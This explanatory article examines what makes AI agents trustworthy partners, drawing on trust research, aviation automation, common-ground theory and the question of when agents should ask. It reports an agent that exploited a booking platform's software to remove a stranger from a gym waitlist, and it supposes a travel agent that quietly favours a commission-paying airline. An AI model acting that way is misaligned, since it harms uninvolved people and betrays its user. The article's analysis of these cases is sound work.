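# What makes AI agents trustworthy collaborators for human users

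## AI agents and the idea of a collaborator

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions. Most agents today consist of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, plus software tools that the model can use, such as a web browser or a mail account. Some agents do a job alone and report at the end. Others work alongside a person, who needs more from them than skill at the job. Like a human colleague, an agent can be brilliant and still be a bad partner if nobody can tell what it's doing or if it carries on after someone tells it to stop. Researchers were asking what makes a machine a good partner long before today's language models existed, and the question has become more pressing now that people can give an agent their passwords and a payment card.

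Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and the passenger has an agent with access to their email, calendar and payment card. The passenger tells it to rebook the trip but to ask before spending more than $400. Products with most of these abilities are already on sale. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can sign in to websites through a password manager, and that paying subscribers in the US are getting a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval.

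### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to make it better at predicting what comes next. Further training steers it toward answers that people find useful. On its own it can only produce text, so a passenger who asks it to rebook a flight will get, at best, good advice on how to do it.

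Developers turn the model into an agent by writing an ordinary program that calls it in a loop. The program gives the model a text containing the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with text that includes a command in a fixed format, such as a search for flights from a given city on a given date. The program checks the format, runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. In the rebooking case, the next command might be to open the passenger's calendar to see which flights would arrive in time for the meeting, and the one after that to read the airline's email about the cancellation. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another command, or when the program stops it. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes and past events outside the model. The program fetches items from it when they look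 relevant.

It's easy to miss that in this design the $400 limit may exist only as a sentence. It sits in the model's input along with the flight lists and the airline's mail, and the model's next command will usually respect it, but nothing in the loop forces that. A developer could instead write the limit into the payment tool, so that any charge above $400 fails until the passenger approves it. Then it no longer matters what the model makes of the sentence. (It does still matter what counts as one charge. Two tickets at $250 each would get through.)

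When an AI system only produces text, a person can catch its mistakes before they have any effect. Someone who gets bad travel advice, for example, can ignore it. Once the system can act, it may send an email or buy a nonrefundable ticket before anyone has checked the decision, and neither action can be undone. Its actions can also affect people who never agreed to deal with an agent. TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026) recounts the case of an Australian user who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking platform's software, removed the person at the top of the waitlist and put the user there instead. It was pursuing the goal it had been given, and nobody had mentioned the other people on the list.

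*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), a review of agent products and research, argues that risks to people grow with the amount of control a user cedes, and that misplaced trust in unsafe systems makes those risks worse. That general tendency is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much control a user should cede, and an agent that needs permission for every click saves its user very little time.

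It is hard to say how many people are ceding control to AI agents. Meta's agent Muse, which can send mail, book travel and shop, became available on September 8, 2026. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up, that a quarter of them used it daily, and that the average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The companies that fulfill such errands see almost none of this activity. In the week of Halloween, outside agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries, out of 320 million rides and deliveries (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*).

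The two sets of numbers don't have to conflict, since people may be shopping through Muse and still ordering their own cars. Uber's chief executive pointed out that ordering a ride takes a median of 50 seconds, which leaves little to delegate. Airbnb's chief executive explained low numbers differently, saying that most travelers like researching their trips. Neither explanation applies to the cancelled flight, because rebooking is slow and few people enjoy it.

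Stakes also seem to affect whether people will delegate to an agent. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 7,675 US adults, 8% of whom said they used agents. About 12% would let an agent book a restaurant, and 5% would let one buy a car. The public relations firm that published the survey sells services to companies worried about AI, so the figures deserve some caution, but one would expect fewer people to delegate the larger purchase.

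### Tool, assistant, collaborator

A flight-search website is a tool, which does nothing unless the passenger operates it. An assistant takes a request and returns a result, such as a list of flights under $400, which the passenger then judges and acts on. A collaborator is an agent that works on a shared task with a person, and each one's actions depend on the other's. For example, while the agent looks for seats, the passenger may be rescheduling a client meeting. The agent needs the new meeting time to know which flights are suitable, and the passenger needs to know which flights are left before promising the client a time. If either fails to pass on this information, the other's work can be wasted.

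The same software can play all of these roles in one afternoon, and the boundaries between them are blurry. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, in *Reckoning with AI Agents*, place agents themselves on a spectrum. People have long argued about whether to call any of these systems a teammate, partly because they are answering different questions. *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, which ten researchers presented in November 2026 at BritCHI, a London conference on how people and computers interact, separates those questions into three perspectives. RC Trust, the research center where two of the ten work, summarizes them in *Tool or Team-Mate?*. The functional perspective concerns what a system does and how independently it does it. The experiential perspective concerns how people perceive it, including whether they trust its recommendations and treat it as a colleague. The normative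 perspective concerns what role it should be allowed to play, who remains accountable and how much control people should keep.

The answers can differ for the same system. The rebooking agent might do everything a human travel assistant would, and write so pleasantly that the passenger comes to think of it as one, but the card bill still goes to the passenger.

The BritCHI paper is conceptual and contains no new experiments, but there is some evidence about how people experience working with an AI teammate. In *Cracking the case together* (2026), a study of people solving a mystery in conversation with an AI, participants who perceived the AI as a teammate or colleague felt stronger team cohesion. Their conversations were also more collaborative and contained more positive emotion. The paper suggests that designers could encourage this without harming performance, which is a much weaker claim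 than that it improves performance.

On the normative side, *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) imagines a workplace in which a system that issues maintenance warnings joins the team. The system would attend the meeting, justify its warning and propose a response, and the staff's oversight of it would become critical discussion with it. The staff would also have to negotiate its powers, such as whether it may coordinate the repair date and assign the repair crew. That last point seems right, and it makes the word "teammate" somewhat less meaningful, because including the system in the meeting doesn't settle what it may do afterwards.

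Mutual dependence, the mark of a collaborator, is a functional criterion, so an agent can meet it and still be a terrible partner. A bad partner is harmful because the person depends on it, whereas someone who merely operates a tool can stop using it.

### Rules that people write and patterns that programs learn

There are two basic ways to get a program to behave as its makers want, and the dispute over how to build trustworthy agents is largely about how to combine them. Refunds are a useful example. In one everyday job that OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists for its agents, the agent notices that a recently bought TV now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The store may in turn use a program to decide whether to pay.

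The store could write the policy as a rule that refunds the difference if the customer bought the item within the last 30 days and the store now sells the same item for less. A knowledge-based system is a program that reasons over facts and rules in a form people can read. Anyone can look up why it refused a request, and the store can shorten the period to 14 days by changing one number.

The store could instead use machine learning, in which a program learns its behavior from examples. These might be ten thousand old requests, each with the decision a clerk made. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its decisions mostly match the clerks'. Nobody writes a 30-day rule into it. It will probably learn to refuse requests at around that age, but it may also learn a pattern that nobody intended, for instance that clerks were more generous in December. To shorten the period, the store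 now needs new examples. In return, it gets a more flexible system. A customer might write, "The telly I got for my mum is way cheaper now, can someone sort it out?" This gives the rule-based program no date or product number to work with, but a learned system can often make sense of it.

The contrast is slightly less sharp for language models, because a developer can put the written policy into the model's input and the model will mostly follow it. But the policy is then just more text that influences learned behavior. No step in the program enforces the rule, which is the same problem as with the $400 limit.

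The knowledge-based approach dominated the first decades of AI. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, recommended treatments for infections by applying rules its developers had gathered from specialists. Such programs were reliable only within their subject, and developers could not write enough rules to cover the variety of the real world. From the late 1990s, much of the field moved toward machine learning, and language models are its most general result so far.

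Hybrids combine learned components with explicit knowledge, and they differ in which part is in charge. A model-led hybrid is built around a learned model, supported by explicit rules, planners or checkers. At the store, a language model would handle the whole exchange with the customer, and a small rule-based checker would block any payment that broke the policy. A knowledge-led hybrid is built around explicit knowledge and reasoning, and uses learned components for selected jobs. At the same store, a learned component might turn the customer's message into a date and a product number, and the written rule would determine the outcome.

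### Where the question came from

Aviation was early to face the problem of working with a machine that acts on its own. By the 1980s, airliners carried flight computers that could climb, turn and descend in a variety of modes, and could sometimes change modes without a command from the crew. Experienced pilots were sometimes unsure what the automation was doing or what it would do next. On some aircraft, the same knob set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, depending on the mode, so a crew could enter a sensible number and get a far steeper descent than they wanted. In such cases the computer was working as designed, and the crew's action would have been correct in the other mode.

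Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, addressed the problem for any complex, changing setting where failure could be grave. They thought many systems in such settings perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that neither communicate nor cooperate. This was nearly the opposite of the traditional explanation, which blamed failures on human error. They wanted designers to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability means that users can redirect it fluently when they see a need to step in.

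Both are harder to provide now than in 2002. A determined pilot could learn an autopilot's fixed set of modes from the manual, but an agent that takes requests in ordinary language has no fixed set of modes to learn.

In *Agents in the long game of AI*, McShane, Nirenburg and English (2024) argue that trustworthy agent collaborators need a knowledge-led hybrid design. They would start from a cognitive architecture, a framework for how an agent's knowledge, reasoning and perception fit together, and add machine learning selectively. They see the usual practice as adding some knowledge to a machine-learning black box. Their position goes well beyond that of Christoffersen and Woods (2002), who described what users must be able to see and do, a demand that designers could meet by any means that worked. McShane and colleagues hold that some means won't work. Most of the agents that people can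 now sign up for are built around a language model, so if McShane and colleagues are right, many people are relying on agents with an unsuitable design.

### What the passenger needs from the agent

The passenger shows trust in the agent by handing over the card. Whether that trust is justified depends on the agent's properties and the arrangements around it, and the example of the cancelled flight illustrates the main ones.

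Suppose the agent finds a seat for $385, and a checked bag costs another $40. The passenger and the agent need a shared understanding of whether the $400 was meant to cover the bag. The agent is predictable if the passenger could have told in advance what it would do, and reliable if it would do as well on another day with the same request. It is transparent if the passenger can see that it is about to buy and can get a true account of why it chose that flight. It is directable if the passenger can stop it when the client calls off the meeting while the agent is on the payment page.

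An honest agent would tell the passenger if it bought the wrong ticket. Loyalty is a separate and realistic concern. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which gives the agent's maker an interest in the purchase that the passenger may not share. Accountability means settling, preferably before the trip, who must explain the mistake and bear the loss if the agent charges the card $900 for a nonrefundable seat to the wrong city.

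## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance is a behavior, letting an outcome depend on what an agent does. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on an agent when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is whatever justifies that willingness, in the agent or in the arrangements around it. People can rely on an agent without really trusting it. Suppose the passenger with the cancelled flight is stuck in a long queue, and the last seat of the day will be gone in ten minutes. They let the agent use the card despite their doubts about the agent.

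Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as only one influence on reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Thomson and Bastian (2023) point out in *Integrating Cognitive Architectures with Foundation Models* that trustworthiness doesn't guarantee trust either.

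People can rely on automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first error misuse and the second disuse. Appropriate reliance means relying on an agent where it does well and checking or overruling it where it does badly. Increasing people's trust in agents is therefore a good aim only where they trust them too little.

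### What makes a partner worth trusting

The most influential account of trustworthiness comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. It traces trust to three perceived characteristics of the other party. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that this person finds acceptable.

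Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee deciding whether to tell a mentor about a mistake. A skilled and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. A kind but inept mentor might tell the wrong people and accidentally damage the employee's career.

Mayer and colleagues leave predictability off the list because someone can be predictable without being trustworthy. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they don't bring any. An AI agent could likewise consistently favor somebody other than its user.

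Lee and See adapt this kind of account to machines, using performance, process and purpose, which correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, such as the rebooking agent's record of finding suitable flights. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation, which includes whether the agent compares full prices or leaves out baggage fees. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether people use it as the designers intended. Purpose matches benevolence less well, because a user may be using the agent exactly as intended even if the designers meant it to steer the user toward a sponsor.

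Lee and See's central recommendation is that trust should match capability. They call a good match "calibration", a term researchers also use for the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success. Trust that is right on average can still have what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that a large drop in the agent's ability produces only a slight drop in trust. Trust can also lack specificity, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the agent's abilities vary between functions or over time. A passenger with highly specific trust might let the agent search for flights unsupervised but check its reading of the fare rules, and might watch it more closely after the airline redesigns its website.

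This match is difficult to reach. Thomson and Bastian, summarizing earlier research, write that people tend to trust AI too little at first and too much once they have experience with it. Lee and See found evidence that trusting people can be better at noticing failures. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but they present this as something to investigate.

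### Trust in a contract

It's still unclear what people trust an agent to do. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust in AI always concerns a contract, meaning any behavior the user expects in a given context, whether or not anyone has written it down. Examples of contracts are "ask before spending more than $400" and "keep my medical emails private."

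Under their definitions, an AI model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model with respect to the contract if they perceive it as trustworthy and accept vulnerability to its actions, so someone who sees no risk does not trust it. The trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

Jacovi and colleagues describe an experiment based on the causal condition. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, change how good the system is, for example by handicapping it, and then measure people's trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

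A system's trustworthiness can lead a person to trust it in two ways. The person may understand how the system actually reasons and find that this matches their own idea of good reasoning. Or they may judge it from outside, by its record or test results, much as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Judging from outside works only if the tests resemble the situations in which the person will later depend on the system.

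A user might trust a good agent only because it writes politely. This trust is appropriate by Lee and See's standard, since its level matches the agent's capability. By Jacovi and colleagues' causal standard it is unwarranted, because the user would keep trusting the agent if an update ruined its flight search but it still wrote politely. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for both judgments, noting that appropriate trust needn't always be warranted. For software that changes every few weeks, the causal standard seems more useful, since trust that matches capability by luck may not match it in the next version.

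Jacovi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a user trusts a system because its interface is attractive. They concede that attractive interfaces and good models tend to go together, because both cost money. The link is probably weaker for courteous prose, because a language model can write politely about a fare rule that it has got completely wrong.

A thermostat is reliable, yet few people would say they trust theirs, partly because so little is at stake on an ordinary evening. Lee and See's definition of trust would cover a thermostat in a refrigerator full of vaccines, since it requires only uncertainty and vulnerability. Jacovi and colleagues would still call this reliance, because they reserve trust for automation to which the user attributes intent. This distinction is awkward because it implies that someone who treats a thermostat as if it had intentions may trust it, while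 an engineer who regards a booking agent as plain software does not trust the agent.

Discretion seems a better way to distinguish the agent from the thermostat. In *Trust and Antitrust*, which helped start the modern philosophical debate, Baier (1986) analyzes trust as letting someone look after a thing we value, with some freedom to decide how. An agent told to rebook a trip has a great deal of this freedom, while a thermostat has none. Such an agent can also go wrong by doing too much. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The babysitter may mean well, but the parents never entrusted the babysitter with the walls. The agent that removed a stranger from a waitlist to secure a gym place made a similar mistake, with a more harmful result.

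The hardest case is an agent that performs well until its aims conflict with the user's. Suppose the maker of a travel-booking agent earns a commission from one airline. As long as that airline has the best flight, the agent books the same flight as an agent loyal to the user would. A year of excellent trips therefore shows what Mayer and colleagues call ability. It is no evidence of benevolence, because the user hasn't seen what the agent does when another airline has a better flight.

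Defining trustworthiness as capability seems inadequate here, because the agent is capable of choosing the rival's flight. Jacovi and colleagues hold that AI has no intent of its own, and that the developer's intent is reflected in which contracts the model can keep. "Capable" then has to cover how the developer has disposed the agent to choose, which stretches the word's usual meaning. Their condition on testing is more helpful. A record without conflicts of interest doesn't resemble the situation the passenger should worry about, so it can't support trust in the agent in that situation. Someone would have to test the agent with a commission at stake.

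### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines. Their argument starts from Baier, who distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them by defining trust as reliance on their good will. Kant's neighbors relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. Baier also observes that reliance can continue after trust is lost. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, people may have to keep buying there, and may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

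Later writers adopted a stricter test, that trusting someone means being open to betrayal by them. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* calls Baier the "innocent progenitor" of that tendency, since her original essay allowed that a trusting person might be "at least let down". Both versions raise an objection to trusting AI. If trust requires good will or the possibility of betrayal, then whatever we trust must have motives toward us or be answerable for what it does. According to the objection, a language model has no good will and can't answer for anything, so we can only rely on it.

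Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, contrary to a European Commission expert group that had recommended building a relationship of trust with AI. Ryan distinguishes three accounts of trust. AI doesn't meet the affective account because it has no emotions, or the normative account because nobody can hold it responsible. It does meet the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes a form of reliance, not trust. Ryan also thinks that calling AI trustworthy is harmful because it diminishes the value of trust between people, encourages users to treat software as a person, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it.

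One reply is that people who say they trust an agent are trusting the company behind it. A company can break its promises, so it can let its customers down. Jacovi and colleagues accept that such trust exists and class it as trust between people by proxy. This view puts responsibility in the right place but gives the passenger little guidance. A passenger who fully trusts the developer's honesty may still need to know whether the agent can handle a ticket with three stopovers, and the developer may not know either.

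The other reply is to use a less demanding notion of trust, such as willingness to depend on an agent when something is at stake. *Keep Trusting* argues that trust in AI and trust between people share a conceptual core but are distinct, so calling an AI system trustworthy need not imply that it has a conscience. Ferrario (2025) found it "somewhat disheartening" that researchers were still having this disagreement at the end of 2025.

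Much of the objection is about the word "trustworthy". If Ryan is right, we should replace "trustworthy agent" with "agent fit to rely on", but the passenger would still need much the same evidence before handing over the card. Two parts of the objection apply whichever term we use. First, an agent that apologizes gracefully may leave the user feeling that someone has taken responsibility when no one has. Second, people of good will handle unforeseen situations roughly as we would want, which is why we don't give our friends a list of rules. If an agent has no good will, its user needs some other protection in those situations, such as a hard limit on the card.

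### Whether people rely on AI where they should

If people relied on AI appropriately, a person working with an AI system should do at least as well as the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined.

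Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people and AI working together did better than people working alone, with a medium to large effect (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro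 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe the AI.

A rough calculation supports this reading. If people and AI made mistakes independently, someone who always knew which to believe would score about 88% on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds. People classifying birds with the AI achieved most of the possible improvement. People judging reviews would have done better by accepting every AI answer.

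The average effect also varied with the type of task, from −0.27 for decisions between fixed options to 0.19 for creating something, such as a text or an image. This difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks could have been chance, as there were only 34 such results. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

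These results are now more of historical interest than a guide to current agents. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a human then made the final decision. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance, which is closer to how people use agents. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages poorly predict the outcome for any particular job. Finally, the studies scored performance on measures the researchers chose, which may not reflect a user's own preferences. For example, a passenger may overrule an agent's choice of flight because they dislike early mornings.

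### Twenty professionals and one agent

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026) is much closer to present practice. The researchers watched five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers at a large technology company do the same task while thinking aloud. All 20 used GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

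The task came from a real hiring assessment for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company and submit it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. The original candidates had several days but no AI.

The instructions state that the assessment's data don't record who actually left, so anyone building the model has to construct a proxy for leaving. This makes it easy to commit an error that data scientists call label leakage. In trials before the study, an agent given only the instructions built the proxy from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. This is like defining "likely to leave" as "sends few emails" and then finding that the number of emails predicts leaving. The resulting model has a meaningless accuracy of 90% or more.

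Two graders scored each notebook for completeness (whether it had all the required parts) and validity (whether the analysis avoided basic errors such as leakage). Ma and colleagues also asked participants to explain their own models, and rated how much of the decision-making each person had kept on a five-point scale.

Those who delegated more finished more and understood less. The rank correlation between human involvement and completeness was −0.59, and between involvement and understanding it was 0.73, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The pattern is already visible in how people planned the work:

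| How participants began | People | Of whom experts | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

One senior designer sent the agent only two prompts all session and ended up with a complete notebook, but couldn't answer any of the questions about it. A data scientist understood everything but finished only an eighth of the task. Experts' understanding averaged 51%, against 22% for novices, but expertise helped only those who used it, and three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three handed the work to three subagents (helper agents that the main agent can start) and ran out of time before reading the result.

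Ma and colleagues also report, on much weaker evidence, that participants who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Validity was 62% among participants with high understanding and 51% among those with low understanding, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scoring may also favor careful participants, because graders skipped any validity question that didn't apply. Someone who never trained a model, for example, had fewer opportunities to make a mistake.

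The trap clearly worked, as 11 of the 15 notebooks with a trained model contained label leakage and none of the people who submitted those 11 had noticed. Two participants who reached 100% completeness had asked for a check, one by having agents critique each other and the other by asking whether the notebook met the requirements, but neither check exposed the leakage. The agent was not the only obstacle to careful review. In a separate exercise without AI, none of the 20 participants objected to a notebook that reported correlations of practically zero, followed by a discussion of what a negative correlation would mean.

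A sample of 20 can show that such failures happen to competent people, and the recordings show how, but the sample is too small to show how common they are. Leakage appeared in four of six experts' models and seven of nine novices', and the two rates would have been identical if one more novice had avoided it. Participants decided for themselves how much to delegate, so the heavy delegators may have differed in other ways. Only one expert distrusted AI, which makes it hard to separate the effects of expertise from those of trust. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The trade-off between finishing and understanding is plausible under a 30-minute limit, but people with several days might manage both.

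The findings on trust are also suggestive. Before the session, participants rated their trust in AI for data science and their comfort with delegating to it. Those who gave higher ratings were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but the graders found their notebooks no more complete or valid. Everyone used the same agent, so differences in the agent's trustworthiness can't explain why some participants were more trusting than others.

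People also judged their own reliance poorly. Seven of the 12 novices kept less control than they had said they usually do, and none kept more. The difference in tasks may explain some of this, since the question was about their normal work and the study task was unfamiliar. The least trusting participant, another designer, delegated anyway, explaining, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." The resulting notebook was 63% complete, and the designer gave the lowest possible rating for confidence in it.

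## Shared understanding between a person and an agent

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and know they share. It allows them to be brief. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes two anesthesiologists during a brain operation. The senior one returns to the room, glances at the monitors and remarks that the patient is "nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart is beating fast. The junior one answers that this is better than "nice and bradycardic". Most other people would learn nothing from this reply, but the senior doctor now knows that the heart had been too slow, and the two can start looking for the cause.

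The passenger with the cancelled flight is brief in the same way. The passenger doesn't mention checked bags in the instruction about the $400, assuming the agent will know what to do about them.

### What working together requires

Klein and colleagues compared conversation, relay races, highway driving and football coaching to find out what coordination depends on. In all of them, people need an agreement to work together, usually unspoken, which the researchers call the Basic Compact. People also need to predict each other's actions well enough to plan their own, be able to redirect each other when conditions change, and have enough common ground to understand each other's messages.

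The Basic Compact commits both parties to give up some short-term goals, to repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and to say so if they drop out. If Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and follows Alice's car, Alice has to drive more slowly than she would like and pass up a shorter but more complicated route. She also has to tell Bob if she decides to go somewhere else. An agent booking a flight breaks the compact if it can't get past the airline's login page and gives up without telling the passenger, who still expects to have a seat.

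### How partners gain and lose common ground

Partners begin with some common ground, such as general knowledge, the conventions of the job and what they know about each other. They add to it as they work, because both remember what has happened and can look at the current state of the task. The rebooking agent may have more information about airline conventions than the passenger does. But it has little information about the passenger beyond what is in its memory and the calendar, and it can't see that the passenger is running through a terminal.

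Partners work to keep common ground by preparing together, reminding each other of things, passing on news the other has missed, and watching for signs of confusion so they can clear it up. Klein and colleagues think some loss is still inevitable, because each partner keeps seeing things the other doesn't. In the incidents they studied, teams also lost common ground because members were new to each other, didn't know the reasons for their orders, or didn't realize how busy a colleague was.

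One kind of failure was so frequent that it was given a name, the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One person assumes that another knows something. The other person doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they are supposed to, so they don't ask. The first person takes the lack of questions as confirmation. In one case, a speaker arranged for a colleague to repeat a talk in Vienna and asked an assistant to send the colleague the presentation. The assistant sent the slides, but the speaker had also meant the handouts for an exercise. The speaker found out that the handouts were missing only by dropping in on the colleague the day before the trip.

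Machines can cause the same breakdown. Suppose a pilot has programmed a landing approach with several altitude limits when air traffic control switches the plane to the parallel runway. When the pilot enters the new runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude limits, which a human copilot would have known still applied. In a simulator study of this situation, four of 18 experienced pilots never noticed the problem, and 12 of the other 14 noticed too late to avoid breaking the limits. Similarly, when a passenger says "actually, look at trains instead," an agent has to work out whether the $400 still applies.

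An acknowledgment isn't enough to prevent this. A message has to reach the other party, who must then read it, understand it and act on it. Someone who acts correctly on a message has almost certainly read it, but someone who has read it may not act on it correctly. An agent that replies "Got it, $400" has shown that it received the number, but it and the user may still disagree about whether the number includes the bag. Klein and colleagues also doubt that routinely reporting back would have saved the Vienna talk, since the assistant had no reason to think anything was missing. They think it would have helped more to explain that the purpose was for the colleague to run the same session. Similarly, a user who says "my employer only reimburses $400" gives the agent more information than one who states only the limit.

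### Ten challenges and a diminished compact

The same group turned this analysis into ten challenges for designers of automation. An agent must be able to enter into a Basic Compact, negotiate goals when the situation changes, and work out plans with people instead of delivering them complete. It should be predictable, accept direction, and make its status and intentions obvious. It must also have an adequate model of what its partners are trying to do and interpret signals such as a pause. Finally, it should help direct people's attention to what matters and keep down the effort of coordinating. Fixed alarm thresholds tend to direct attention badly because they trigger alerts too often or too late.

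Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that designers should meet these challenges by making machines better at supporting the ways partners depend on each other, not by making the machines more independent. Much of that support is optional, such as mentioning that one is running late or offering to collect a colleague's prescription on the way past the drugstore. From their own observations, Johnson and colleagues suggest that this optional support separates great teams from good ones.

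Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation then existing or on the horizon could enter fully into the kind of compact that people form. They thought some future agents might manage a diminished version, as a young child does when helping with the dishes, but that these agents would take language too literally, anticipate poorly and miss nuance. For example, the navigation websites of 2004 could find the fastest or shortest route, but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the driver already knows and which landmarks they would recognize.

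An agent built on a language model can make a decent attempt at finding the least confusing route, and it can ask the driver which landmarks they know, so literal-mindedness is no longer the main obstacle. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) therefore sets a higher standard than the diminished compact. It calls for machine partners that understand us, that we can understand, and that share our understanding of the world.

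The commitment to notice and repair missing common ground is the part of the compact that still causes trouble. A person can often do this by watching a colleague's face, but an agent working from a typed request mostly has to ask.

### When an agent should ask

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context don't determine what the user wants done. Whether a request is clear therefore depends on what context the recipient has. For example, "Get me there in time for the meeting" is clear to an agent that can read the passenger's calendar but underspecified for one that can't.

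Questions take up the user's time, so a sensible rule is for an agent to ask only when the expected cost of guessing exceeds the cost of interrupting. Suppose two flights fit the user's request, and the agent has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong one, which would cost the user $200. The expected cost of guessing is 0.3 × $200 = $60. If an interruption costs the user $10 worth of time and patience, the agent should ask. If the chance of a mistake were below 5%, the expected cost of guessing would be less than $10, and the agent should choose without asking.

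This calculation assumes that the answer removes all doubt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version from decision theory:

net value of a question = V(after the answer) − V(now) − cost of asking

V is the expected value of the best decision the agent can make with what it knows. In the example, V(now) is −$60 and V(after) is $0, so the question has a net value of $50. If the passenger's answer were vague enough to leave a 10% chance of error, V(after) would be −$20 and the net value would fall to $30.

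A question can produce a lot of information without being useful. If only middle seats are left, asking whether the passenger prefers the window or the aisle can't improve the booking. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask questions, therefore values a question by comparing the result of asking it with the result of carrying on, including any questions the agent would have asked later anyway.

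Whether an agent should ask or guess also depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. Suppose the passenger can cancel the ticket for free today and will certainly read the confirmation. A wrong choice then costs perhaps $15 of trouble, and the expected cost of guessing is $4.50. The agent should buy the ticket and report what it bought. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier research on clarifying questions generally ignored the option of correcting a mistake afterward, because it assumed that the conversation ended once the agent acted.

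The downside of interrupting someone also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention, with an agent that can keep working while it waits for a reply. The rebooking agent could send its question about the bag and continue comparing flights. But if the last seat is about to sell and the passenger isn't answering, waiting could mean losing the seat.

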